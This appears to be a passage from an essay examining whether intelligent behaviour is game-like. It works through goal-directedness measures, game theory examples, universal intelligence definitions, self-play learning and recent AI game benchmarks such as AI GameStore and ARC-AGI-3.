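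*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that predicting behaviour from the intentional stance isn't the same as finding its causes, and that observers may disagree about how much agency to assume. Dennett thinks such a predictive pattern does identify a cause. A "Free Lunch" sign would draw more people into a restaurant in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what the sign means to passers-by would affect the crowd more than changing its lettering. The best way to predict the difference is to ask what people come to believe. Citing those beliefs gives a causal explanation, though it leaves out the mechanism in people's brains.

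Dennett rejects the view that the pattern is "only in the eyes of the beholders". Astrologers see patterns too, but nobody has become rich by betting on them. However, he accepts that two observers can find different patterns in the same behaviour. Jones and Brown might each have a theory of what Ella believes and wants. Both theories predict her behaviour well, but they sometimes disagree, for example about whether she will order steak or lobster. If each is right about equally often when they disagree, there may be no deeper fact about which theory describes her real beliefs.

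The philosopher Donald Davidson compared such theories to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which describe the same temperature with different numbers. Dennett thinks the comparison fails because the theories, unlike the scales, can lead to different bets. For goals, doubling every utility is like changing the scale, and it leaves MEG unchanged. "This cheese" and "any cheese" differ by more than scale, because they lead to different predictions about behaviour when someone swaps the piece for another. For some pairs of goals, though, the evidence might never favour either one, as with Jones and Brown.

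Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far Dennett's account is committed to real patterns, and proposes a stricter test. If a physical system really has a pattern, a short computer program should be able to translate the system's states into that pattern. An interpretation that needs a long list of special cases would do badly on this test, even if it fitted the system's past behaviour well.

### What stays fixed once the observer has chosen

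A measurement can depend on the observer's choices and still give a definite result. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines agents relative to "lenses", which determine which differences between states count, and "horizons", which set how far ahead to look. These choices are part of the definition, and the paper calls this dependence "not an arbitrary observer effect". Two systems are comparable when the lens and horizon are the same for both.

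Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using measures of goal-directedness as tools if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only where they fit. They would prefer to simulate many interacting agents and watch for features such as persistence. But whoever runs a simulation also has to decide what to record and what counts as persistence, so this doesn't remove the observer's choices.

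A system's MEG depends on the variables, as with the mouse that always goes left, and on the candidate goals, as in the maze with cheese and nuts. The choice of boundary between the system and its environment can matter just as much. Suppose a mouse always tries to go towards the cheese, but its legs carry it the wrong way one time in five. If its legs count as part of the environment, its decision is which way to try to go, which it always gets right, so it scores 0.69. If its legs count as part of the mouse, its decision is the movement itself, which is right only 80% of the time, so it scores 0.19.

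Once we have chosen the variables, the candidate goals and the boundary, the score depends only on the mouse's policy and the maze, so anyone who makes the same choices will get the same score. A mouse that moves completely at random scores 0 for every utility function, so no choice of goal can make it look purposeful, but moving the boundary can. If the mouse tosses a coin to choose its direction and we count the coin as part of the environment, the mouse follows the coin perfectly and scores 0.69 for ending up on the side the coin indicates.

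## When does a goal-directed process count as a game?

An observer who decides where a system ends also decides what counts as a second player. Suppose an experimenter places cheese in a maze for a mouse to find. We can treat the placement as a chance event, like a coin toss, or treat the experimenter as an opponent who is trying to keep the mouse hungry. Only the second description puts the mouse in a strategic game, although the maze and the mouse's moves are the same in both. We therefore need to specify what "game-like" means before asking whether intelligent behaviour is game-like.

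### Three claims

People who call intelligent behaviour game-like may mean any of the following:

- The representation claim: we can write any goal-directed process as a game.
- The explanation claim: strategic reasoning explains intelligent behaviour. People and animals act as they do because they work out what others will do.
- The skill claim: intelligence consists in skill at games.

A mathematical construction is enough to support the representation claim. The explanation claim needs evidence about how people and animals make choices, and the skill claim needs an argument about what intelligence is. We can also accept one claim and reject the others. For example, we can write a mouse's search for cheese as a game without thinking that the mouse reasons about anyone.

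Someone can think highly of game theory without accepting a strong version of the explanation claim. In *Strategic interaction*, the social theorist Jon Elster (2015) says the theory may come to be seen as the most important advance in twentieth-century social science, but calls its value "partly explanatory, but mainly conceptual". It sometimes explains behaviour that had seemed puzzling, but more often it clarifies the structure of a situation.

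### Parametric and strategic choice

The fugitive's choice of bridge was parametric at first, and became strategic when he faced a pursuer who could anticipate him. In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, Elster distinguishes parametric from strategic environments in the same way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. To move the rock, you need to know its weight, how firmly it sits in the ground and how steep the slope is. A person who sees the kick coming may dodge or hit back, depending on how he expects you to respond.

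An environment can react to actions and still be parametric. The rock reacts to the kick, and a room warms up when a thermostat turns on the heater. An environment full of people can be parametric too. In a perfectly competitive market, each firm is too small to affect the price, so it can decide how much to produce without thinking about any particular rival. A monopolist with many small customers doesn't have to outguess them either. The Encyclopedia calls both arrangements very unusual, but the managers of such firms could be highly intelligent without reasoning strategically.

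One sign of a strategic choice is that an agent can gain by giving up an option. In a parametric choice this never helps, because the agent could always have ignored the option. The Encyclopedia's example is the story that the Spanish conqueror Cortés burned his ships after landing in Mexico, so his soldiers could not retreat and had to fight hard. In the story, the Aztecs saw the fire, concluded that the commander must have good reason for such confidence, and withdrew.

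The ships matter because soldiers' own reasoning can lead to their army's defeat. Each soldier may think that if the defence succeeds, it will probably succeed without him, and that if it fails, he will die for nothing. Either way, he seems better off running. If all the soldiers reason like this, they all run, even if each would have preferred that everyone stay and fight. The explanation claim is most useful in cases like this, because no soldier's goal, taken alone, would explain the result.

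### Turning a decision into a game

If we allow games with only one player, the mouse's task of getting the cheese counts as a game. The mouse has four deterministic strategies, since it can go left or right for each position of the cheese, and its payoff is its expected utility. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own, so with one player it is the best policy.

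We can do the same with any decision problem, so the representation claim is true if one player is enough. But "game" is then just another word for "decision problem", and finding the equilibrium is the same as finding the best policy. The ball in the bowl also counts as a game if we call its possible resting places strategies and give lower places higher payoffs, as we could with selection functions.

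The other method is to add Nature as a second player, whose strategies are the possible states of the world. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen explain in *Philosophy of Game Theory* that decision theory treats outcomes as "moves of nature", with probabilities that come from outside the model. In game theory, players use each other's payoffs and reasoning to estimate what the others will do. To make Nature a player in this sense, we have to give it payoffs, and our choice of payoffs can change the answer.

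Suppose a risky option gives a utility of 0 in a bad state and 100 in a good one, while a safe option gives 10 in both. The two states are equally likely. The utilities already account for any dislike of risk.

| Option | Bad state | Good state | Expected utility | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Safe | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

An agent that maximises expected utility takes the risky option, because 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50. If Nature is instead an opponent whose payoff is minus the agent's, it would answer the risky option with the bad state, so the agent should choose the option whose worst result is best. This rule, called maximin, selects the safe option. Choosing at random between the two doesn't help, because an agent that takes the risky option with probability *p* gets 10 × (1 − *p*) on average in the bad state, which is highest when *p* is 0.

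Over 100 such choices, the risky option would pay about 5,000 and the safe one 1,000. The agent gives up the difference because maximin ignores the probabilities. The risky option has higher expected utility whenever the good state has more than a 10% chance. An agent using maximin rejects it even if the good state is 99.9% likely or pays a million. Using maximin here means acting as if the bad state had at least a 90% chance.

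We could give Nature other payoffs. If it shared the agent's payoffs, it would choose the good state when the agent chose the risky option. If its payoff were always 0, it would have no reason to prefer either state, and we would have to find the probabilities by studying the world, just as we would without a second player. Making Nature a player therefore either assumes that it has motives or adds nothing to the original problem.

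Maximin does guarantee the agent at least 10, which may be worth having if nobody knows the probabilities. It is also the right rule if a swindler sets the state after seeing which option the agent picks, but then the agent has a real opponent.

### Two mice and one piece of cheese

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes two mice in a grid with cheese at one end. Each can smell the cheese and watch the other. In the competitive version, the mice are opponents, each wanting to reach the cheese first.

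Some illustrative numbers show what the second mouse changes. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or right, and each mouse's nose is right 80% of the time, independently of the other's. Mouse B smells cheese on the left but sees mouse A set off to the right. The probability that the cheese is on the left depends on what A is doing:

- If A is following its nose, the two pieces of evidence cancel out. The probability is (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5.
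- If A is bluffing by moving away from what it smells, its move to the right suggests that it also smelled cheese on the left. The probability is (0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.94.
- If A is equally likely to be doing either, its move provides no information, and B is left with the 0.8 from its own nose.

If A bluffed at a fixed rate, B could learn that rate just as it learns how slippery the ice is, and B's choice would still be parametric. But A gains from a bluff only if B follows it. Once B learns to ignore A's first move, A does better by going straight to the cheese. B can then do better by following A again, which gives A a reason to bluff again, so there is no fixed rate for B to learn.

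Rajcic and Søgaard argue that measures such as MEG assume that other agents' decisions don't affect the agent's utility. They add that game theory has its own strong assumptions, such as common knowledge, which means that all the players know the game, know that the others know it, and so on. Both points are fair, but they go too far in concluding that allowing for mutual influence between agents makes modelling goal-directedness computationally intractable. The difficulty they describe comes from methods that need exponentially more computation as the number of possible decisions or strategies grows, so we can still solve many small games by hand.

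In Rajcic and Søgaard's cooperative version, both mice benefit if either finds the cheese. Each mouse's utility depends on the other's decision, because a mouse that goes the wrong way still benefits if the other goes the right way. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from the shared benefit that there is no such dependence. If neither mouse could smell anything, they would do best to go in opposite directions, which neither could arrange alone. A strategic game therefore doesn't have to be a contest, although only the competitive version gives a mouse a reason to bluff.

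### Matching pennies and a score of zero

Matching pennies is a simpler game in which being unpredictable is an advantage. Two players each show heads or tails at the same time. If the coins match, the first player wins a penny from the second. Otherwise, the second wins a penny from the first.

Suppose the second player shows heads with probability *q*. The first player's expected utility is then

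- *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 for showing heads
- (1 − *q*) − *q* = 1 − 2*q* for showing tails.

If *q* is more than ½, the first player should always show heads, and if it is less, he should always show tails. The second player therefore loses money if the first notices a bias in his play, and the first player loses money if the second notices one in his. In the only equilibrium, both players show heads half the time.

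We can now calculate the first player's MEG for winning, using MacDermott and colleagues' definition and treating the second player as part of the environment. She mixes evenly, so *q* is ½.

1. Heads and tails both have an expected utility of 0. Every policy is some mixture of the two, so 0 is the only level of expected utility the player can attain.
2. The most random policy with an expected utility of 0 is the even mixture. The set of policies that MEG uses to predict his behaviour therefore contains only that one.
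3. The even mixture gives each action a probability of ½, which is exactly what guessing by chance would give. Whatever he shows, the difference is log ½ − log ½ = 0.

Against an opponent who chooses heads or tails at random with equal probability, every policy therefore has a MEG of 0. A player who randomises carefully to avoid being exploited gets the same score as one who always shows heads because he hasn't understood the rules. Neither player's choices can change his average winnings. They do affect who wins each round, so the result doesn't follow from the guarantee that MEG is 0 for anything a system can't influence.

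Changing how the opponent plays would reveal some strategic players. If she started showing heads 70% of the time, a player who noticed and switched to always showing heads would win 0.4 pennies a round on average, and his MEG would rise to log 2 ≈ 0.69. Kenton and colleagues use causal experiments to test for this kind of adaptation. A cautious player who kept mixing evenly would still have a MEG of 0, as any completely random behaviour does. He may have chosen this policy deliberately, since it guarantees that he breaks even on average against any opponent, while always showing heads could lose every round.

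The best mixture isn't always an even one. Take the fugitive at the three bridges again, and suppose the pursuer only wants him dead and doesn't mind how he dies. Wherever she waits, she removes his chance of surviving by that route. He should therefore choose his probabilities so that she removes the same amount at every bridge:

P(safe) × 1 = P(rocky) × 0.9 = P(cobras) × 0.8.

This gives probabilities of about 30%, 33% and 37%, so he should use the most dangerous bridge most often. He survives about 60% of the time wherever she waits.

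The pursuer's best strategy is to choose a bridge at random, waiting at the safe one about 40% of the time, the rocky one 34% and the one with cobras 26%. The fugitive then has the same 60% chance of surviving at every bridge, so his MEG for surviving is 0 whatever he does. This happens whenever an opponent's mixed strategy makes all of a player's options equally good, so a measure that treats the opponent as a fixed part of the environment can miss strategic play.

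Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen discuss the related puzzle of why anyone would randomise. If the fugitive's options are all equally good, he loses nothing by always choosing the same one. The game theorist Robert Aumann called this feature of mixed strategies "intuitively problematic". Randomising prevents the pursuer from exploiting a predictable choice, but the fugitive's payoffs against her present strategy don't reflect that benefit.

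### Strategies that nobody chose

One answer to the puzzle is that a mixture can describe a population. Suppose many fugitives cross the river, and 30% of them always take the safe bridge, 33% the rocky one and 37% the one with cobras. The pursuer faces the same odds as before, although no individual fugitive randomises.

Evolutionary game theory applies this idea to inherited behaviour. An animal inherits its strategy rather than choosing it, and the payoff is how fast the strategy reproduces compared with its competitors. Unlike players' utilities in ordinary game theory, these payoffs can be compared with one another, and evolutionary models depend on that comparison.

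The stag hunt shows how such a model works. In Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen's version, two hunters have lost sight of each other, and each must decide whether to keep hunting a stag, which takes two people, or catch a hare alone. Each gets 2 if both hunt the stag, while a lone stag hunter gets 0. A hare hunter gets 1 whatever the other does. Both hunting the stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hares. For hunters who reason, the stag is the better choice if they think the other is more than 50% likely to hunt it too.

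Now suppose animals inherit one of the two strategies and meet at random, and their payoffs are their average numbers of offspring. If a share *s* of the population hunts stags, a stag hunter has 2*s* offspring on average and a hare hunter has 1. When *s* is 60%, stag hunters have 1.2 offspring each, so their share of the next generation is

(0.6 × 1.2) / (0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 1) ≈ 64%.

If the share of stag hunters starts high enough, it keeps rising until nearly the whole population hunts stags. If it starts at 40%, it falls to about 35% in the next generation and keeps falling towards zero. The population ends up in one of the same two equilibria as hunters who reason, although no animal has formed any expectation about another.

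A successful evolutionary model therefore supports the representation claim but not the explanation claim. Elster calls an environment of evolving organisms strategic or "quasi-strategic", and argues that only humans are capable of strategic behaviour. Whether he is right about other animals depends on how they make decisions, which a model of inherited strategies does not establish.

Elster gives a related argument about foresight. In his simplified model, natural selection keeps any small mutation that helps an organism reproduce and eliminates any that doesn't. It can't forgo an improvement now to get a better one later (waiting), or take a loss now to make a larger gain possible (an indirect strategy). People do both, and his simplest example of an indirect strategy is economic investment.

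The stag hunt illustrates this difference. In a population of hare hunters, a single mutant that hunts stags has no partner and leaves no offspring, although every animal would have twice as many offspring if they all hunted stags. Two people in the same position could agree to hunt a stag the next day. Elster presumes that such limits generally hold but allows exceptions, such as when a change in the environment happens to open a route to a better result.

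### Chess and bluffing

Von Neumann reportedly suggested that chess isn't a game at all. The mathematician Jacob Bronowski, who worked with him in England during the Second World War, recalled the conversation in *The Long Childhood* (1973), the last episode of his television series *The Ascent of Man*. Bronowski had asked whether game theory was about games like chess. As he remembered it, von Neumann replied that chess is "a well-defined form of computation", with a right procedure in any position, whereas real games and real life involve bluffing and asking what the other person is going to do.

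Von Neumann had died in 1957, sixteen years before the broadcast, so the wording depends on one man's memory of a conversation about three decades earlier. But the contrast is sound. Both chess players can see the whole board, so in principle backward induction gives a best move in every position, and a player who knows it doesn't need to bluff or randomise. In poker, the cards are hidden, and a player who bets heavily only on good hands soon reveals those hands to opponents.

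Chess is still a game in the formal sense, since it has two players with strategies and opposed payoffs. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen use it as the archetypal example of an interactive situation. Von Neumann's distinction is better understood as separating games that a player could solve by calculation alone from games in which a player must stay unpredictable.

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* describes calculating the best move on the assumption that both sides play perfectly as impossible in practice, even in checkers. Playing this way may not be the best policy anyway, because a real opponent has similar limitations. A chess player who expects her opponent to miss a trap may set it even though a perfect opponent would avoid it. This takes strategic reasoning that a complete solution of chess wouldn't require.

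The same article finds no very close relation between von Neumann's theory and how game-playing machines work. These machines play more like expert but limited human players, who judge positions by incomplete evaluations. AlphaGo's policy network doesn't even search ahead. Skill at a strategic game therefore doesn't have to come from strategic reasoning, so evidence for the skill claim isn't automatically evidence for the explanation claim. In matching pennies, a player can follow a strategy that no opponent can exploit without any skill, by tossing the coin.

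## What supports the claim that all intelligent activity is game-playing?

People who connect intelligence with games usually have in mind a much wider range of games than a single one like matching pennies, which may not take any intelligence to play well. Some define intelligence as the ability to do well at every possible task, and represent each task as a game. Others argue that competition produces intelligence, or that the games people invent exercise all the abilities they need elsewhere in life.

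### A score over every possible environment

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Its example of an environment is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is always to guess one. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up 64% of the time, and an intelligent player will notice and start guessing two. Legg and Hutter think almost any game, problem or test fits this pattern of actions, observations and rewards.

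Their formula for the intelligence of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

- μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the policy can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. This length depends on the "reference machine", the idealised computer that runs the program.
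- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit.

The environments must be weighted unequally, because infinitely many equal positive weights can't add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, if an intelligence test includes the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected next number is 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but choosing it would not seem intelligent.

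The weights strongly favour generalists. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 10 bits. A specialist that gets a reward of 1 only in the third scores 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. A mediocre generalist that gets 0.5 in each of the first two and nothing in the third scores 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

For this reason, Legg and Hutter expect Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to score very low. A program that just keeps a table of which action has brought the best rewards after each observation would score higher. They point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

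The formula supports the representation claim (that we can write any goal-directed process as a game) only if one-player games count. It treats any other players as part of the environment. For a mouse competing with another mouse, the second mouse's behaviour is one more thing to learn about, like the bias of the coins. The formula supports the skill claim (that intelligence is skill at games) if "game" means any task with a score. It doesn't support the explanation claim, because an agent can earn a high score without reasoning about what anyone else will do.

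### What the weights leave open

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes the formula as inspiration for a scale that runs from human-level AI to a theoretical upper limit, AIXI. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter defined, gets the highest possible score, but no computer could run it.

The most damaging objection comes from a paper co-written by Hutter himself. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that the score depends heavily on the reference machine. For any policy that a computer can follow, such as doing nothing, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but never gives it reward again once it deviates. On some reference machines, the program for this environment is so short that the environment gets nearly all the weight. Doing nothing then scores almost as high as any policy can. With another choice of machine,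 AIXI scores close to the minimum.

This is a new version of the trivial utility function, which rewards a system for doing whatever it does. Here the arbitrary policy is hidden in the weights. One response is to exclude unnatural machines, but Leike and Hutter find no accepted definition of a natural machine.

A simple reference machine may work well enough in practice. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), by Legg and Joel Veness, turns the formula into a test by running random programs on one. Agents that the researchers expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and minor changes to the machine did not change the results qualitatively. The researchers tried only one basic design, and they describe the result as a single data point.

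A second objection is that simple environments count for too much. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) argues that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on the ones below that. The usual reply is that complex environments are so numerous that their combined weight is still substantial. The objection must hold above some level of complexity, because the weights have a finite sum and the environments above that level add very little to it. But nothing in the formula sets that level at 100 bits.

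Using a single scale is also open to question. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) observes that adding up weighted results assumes we can meaningfully compare performance across all environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. We can accept that intelligent agents meet many kinds of problems without accepting that one set of weights is correct.

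### A test made of games

No computer can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so nobody can calculate the universal score either. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, propose a practical version that uses only games and takes computing time into account:

1. Write each game in a game description language. Its complexity is the length of its description plus the logarithm of the time it takes to run. With logarithms in base 2, a 100-bit game that takes 1,024 steps has a complexity of 110.
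2. Choose games at random, so that each extra unit of complexity halves a game's chance of being chosen.
3. Give the agent a fixed amount of time for each game. It can practise first, and decides for itself when to start the part that counts.
4. Average its results over the chosen games. Simpler games come up more often, so the average needs no further weights.

The practice phase lets an agent explore without being scored. If every attempt counted, the agent might be too cautious to explore, and if the test instead rewarded improvement, the agent could play badly at first to make its later results look better. The test can stop at any time, and becomes more accurate the longer it runs.

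Schaul and his co-authors adapt their definition of a game from the games researcher Jesper Juul. A game must have rules and measurable outcomes of different value, and an agent must be able to affect the outcome by acting on full or partial knowledge of the game's state. Juul also requires that the player make an effort and care about the outcome, and that the consequences be optional and negotiable. Schaul and his co-authors drop these conditions because defining a game by the player's effort would already assume the intelligence they want to measure.

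Without those conditions, the definition covers much more than games. Filling in a tax return has rules and a measurable outcome, and what we write affects how much we owe. But it isn't a game in Juul's sense, because the consequences aren't optional, or in Suits's, because nobody accepts the tax rules just so they can fill in the form. As the definition gets wider, the claim that all intelligent activity is game-playing gets closer to meaning that all intelligent activity can be scored.

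The weights are still a problem because they depend on the language used to describe the games. Noughts and crosses takes two pages in a Stanford language for game-playing competitions, but six lines in Ludi, a language designed for board games, so it would come up far more often in a test based on Ludi. A fixed opponent's program also adds to the length of a game's description, so chess against Deep Blue has much less weight than chess against an opponent that moves at random. For games with several players, the researchers also suggest ranking agents against each other, as chess ratings do.

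Schaul and colleagues argue that interesting games will decide how agents rank, even if most random games are pointless, because every agent will fail at impossible games and every reasonably intelligent one will master trivial games. The interesting games may still test only a narrow set of abilities, and they accept that this objection has some force if the language used to describe games can express only a narrow class of them.

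A test can be formally general and still give weak evidence for the skill claim, because it can miss what we want to measure. In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) describe an early experiment with a prototype test that gave people and fairly simple learning programs the same exercises, presented as pictures to the people and as symbols to the programs. The people did not clearly do better than the programs. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo suggest several reasons, including that the patterns were simple and the exercises had no social side, and conclude that the prototype didn't measure intelligence properly.

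### Is reward enough?

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Reward is enough* that we can understand intelligence and all its abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. Their argument is about which abilities arise when an agent pursues a single goal, while the reward hypothesis is about whether rewards can express every goal.

The main example in "Reward is enough" is a squirrel that acts to reduce its hunger. To do this well, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them in wind and snow, choose where to store them and remember the places. It may also have to mislead other squirrels about where its stores are. Pursuing one simple goal in a complicated world therefore requires perception, movement, planning, memory and social intelligence. A kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness would need many of the same abilities, so the exact choice of reward may not matter much.

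AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, provides the evidence from games. Earlier researchers had worked separately on openings, tactics and endgames in Go. AlphaZero's only reward was +1 for winning or −1 for losing at the end of each game, yet it discovered new openings, learned to balance attack and defence, and played safely when ahead. The same method produced different abilities in chess and in shogi, a Japanese board game.

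Silver and colleagues recognise that someone could choose a reward to produce any behaviour, such as a point for each object correctly named. They make the stronger claim that these abilities arise without anyone rewarding them directly. But part of this claim is true almost by definition. If a squirrel can't get the most food without a good memory, any squirrel that gets the most food has a good memory. It is uncertain whether agents can learn such behaviour by trial and error in a world as rich as ours. Go, which Silver and colleagues call a simple environment, is weak evidence that they can, because its rules are exact, its result is clear and a computer can play it millions of times.

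In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) respond that a single number is too little and propose a vector reward, which keeps a separate score for each objective. Suppose one route gives a squirrel 8 units of food and 4 of danger, and another gives 5 of food and 1 of danger. If the reward is food minus danger, both routes get 4. When the squirrel later has young to protect, it can tell which route is safer only if it has kept the separate scores. In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) objects more broadly, denying that reward maximisation explains many of the abilities on the original list, including perception, language and imitation.

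Even if Silver and colleagues are right, their hypothesis gives no general support to the explanation claim, that strategic reasoning explains intelligent behaviour. The squirrel may reason strategically when it bluffs, but not when it chooses a good nut. Silver and colleagues say that researchers often treat social intelligence as an equilibrium between several agents, but they prefer to treat it as one agent maximising its reward, partly because this can cover irrational people, such as an angry aggressor whom the agent has to calm down.

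### Learning from an opponent

AlphaZero learned by self-play, using the results of games against itself to improve. Unlike a fixed opponent, the opponent in self-play improves as the program does, so the games stay difficult. A program that beats a beginner 99% of the time learns little from another game, because the result provides only about 0.08 bits of information on average, whereas a game between equal players provides one bit. Self-play also keeps producing new positions for the program to solve, without anyone having to design them.

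AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo, which combined self-play with other methods, beat the leading Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. According to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), experts had not expected a program to play at this level for at least another ten years. The book describes its subject as one kind of intelligence, the kind needed for two-person games of tactics and strategy, which is a more modest description than some advocates would give.

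Training against an opponent that adapts doesn't always lead to progress. In rock-paper-scissors, a player trained to beat rock learns to play paper, one trained to beat paper learns scissors, and one trained to beat scissors goes back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, but the third is no better than the first. Training against a mixture of past versions can avoid the cycle, and the best strategy is to play each move a third of the time. Self-play also needs rules that a computer can apply millions of times, and those rules stay the same however much the players improve.

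Some learning methods are games even when the task isn't. Boosting combines many weak rules into an accurate one. *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) describes it as a game in which one player decides how much weight each training example gets, and the other looks for a rule that does well with those weights.

Suppose there are three emails to sort into spam and genuine messages, and three rules that each get only one email wrong, a different one for each rule. In the corresponding game, the first player divides weight among the emails and the second chooses a rule that is right on as much of the weight as possible. However the first player divides the weight, at least one email gets no more than a third of it, so the rule that fails only on that email is right on at least two thirds. Von Neumann's theorem about two-player games then guarantees a mixture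 of rules that is right at least two thirds of the time on every email. Here an even mixture achieves this because two of the three rules are right on each email, so a majority vote sorts all the emails correctly.

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) introduced generative adversarial networks, which also have two players. One network produces artificial images, for example, and the other tries to distinguish them from real ones. In the ideal equilibrium, the artificial images have the same distribution as the real ones, and the second network can only guess which are real.

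Both methods support the representation claim, since they turn learning problems into two-player games with opposed payoffs. But the players are parts of the learning procedure, and the same problems can be described or solved in other ways. Statisticians can derive a standard form of boosting by reducing a single measure of error step by step, with no second player. Other image-making programs learn without an opponent. So a game can be a good way to train a program even if the program isn't playing one when it later sorts emails or draws a picture.

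### Do human games contain every human skill?

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) give a more direct argument for the skill claim in *AI GAMESTORE*. They argue that people invent and pass on games partly to prepare for life's challenges. Strategy games, for instance, exercise planning, and role-playing games exercise social skills. If they are right, the space of all games people could invent and enjoy would contain, in concentrated form, the skills people need.

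This space of games differs from the ones Legg, Hutter and Schaul had in mind because it gives weight to games people are likely to create and spread. Most random programs are games nobody would want to play. The new weights may be more relevant to human life, but a test that uses them measures human-like intelligence rather than intelligence in general.

To test AI systems in this way, Ying and his co-authors began with 7,500 games from Apple's App Store and Steam and kept the 100 that were popular, highly rated and suitable for a short test. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a simplified version of each game, and people played these versions and suggested corrections. Three annotators then rated how much each game required each of seven abilities, including memory, planning and social reasoning.

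The researchers recruited 106 people, who each played ten of the games for two minutes per game. They also tested seven models that process text and images. The models were too slow to play in real time, so the game paused every second while the model chose its next actions. Each model could keep notes.

The best model scored 8.5% of the human median, and the differences between the top six were not statistically significant. The models took 12 to 18 times as long as people. They did worst at games that required memory, planning or working out how an unfamiliar world behaves.

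The 8.5% is not a typical score for a single game. The models made almost no progress on 30–40% of the games, scored 10–30% of the human median on most of the others, and beat the median on a few easy ones. Ying and colleagues raised any score below 1 to 1, then combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the 100 scores together and takes the hundredth root. The gap between models and people is real, but its exact size depends on this scoring. For example, a model that scores 1 on 35 games and 25 on the other 65 has an ordinary average of 16.6 but a geometric mean of 8.1. If the minimum were 0.1 and the model scored that on the same 35 games, its geometric mean would be 3.6.

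These scores measure skill at games, and don't show that intelligence consists in that skill. The experiment also suggests that a model can do demanding intellectual work without being good at games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could write the code for all 100 games with some human help, but Claude Opus 4.5, a related model, scored less than 10% of the human median when it played them.

The selection of games also favours some skills over others. Each game had to be playable within a few minutes, have a measurable score and need little specialised knowledge. The researchers say poker fails the last condition, so their filter excludes one of the clearest cases of strategic reasoning. They acknowledge that their collection covers only casual digital games. A sample of 100 short games can't establish that people have invented games that exercise most human skills, though they may well have.

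### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

Stronger models than those Ying and colleagues tested are now available, and scores on another collection of games have since risen quickly. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives about 0.5% as the best score by a leading AI model when the test came out in March 2026. Its later reports, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, give scores of 30.2% in July and 62.7% in September.

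GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day, but with a different harness (the software that connects a model to the games). The 62.7% comes from the Foundation's Standard harness, which treats models from different developers alike, while the 99.9% comes from its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed to help the model manage information from earlier in a game. The difference between the scores therefore doesn't reflect progress over time, and only the 62.7% should be compared with other models' scores.

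The rise makes it unsafe to conclude from AI GameStore that AI models in general can't learn unfamiliar games. It doesn't show how newer models would do at AI GameStore, where the games keep moving and many involve physical reasoning. The Foundation also says it isn't claiming that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence. A high score therefore supports the skill claim only if skill at these games carries over to other activities.

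### Does skill at games carry over?

If intelligence is skill at games, we might expect people who get better at a demanding game to get better at other things too. Chess is a good test, because many schools teach it hoping to improve children's reasoning or mathematics.

In *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?* (2016), Sala and Gobet combined the results of 24 studies and found a modest average benefit from chess instruction. But few of the studies compared chess with another new activity, so the children might have improved because of the extra attention or excitement. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), they reported that better-designed studies of chess, music and memory training tended to find smaller effects.

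A large experiment in England supports their doubts. Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues (2018), in *Does Teaching Children How to Play Cognitively Demanding Games Improve Their Educational Attainment?*, studied about 4,000 children in 100 primary schools, some of which were randomly chosen to offer chess lessons. A year after the lessons ended, children in the schools that had offered chess were no better at mathematics than children in the other schools.

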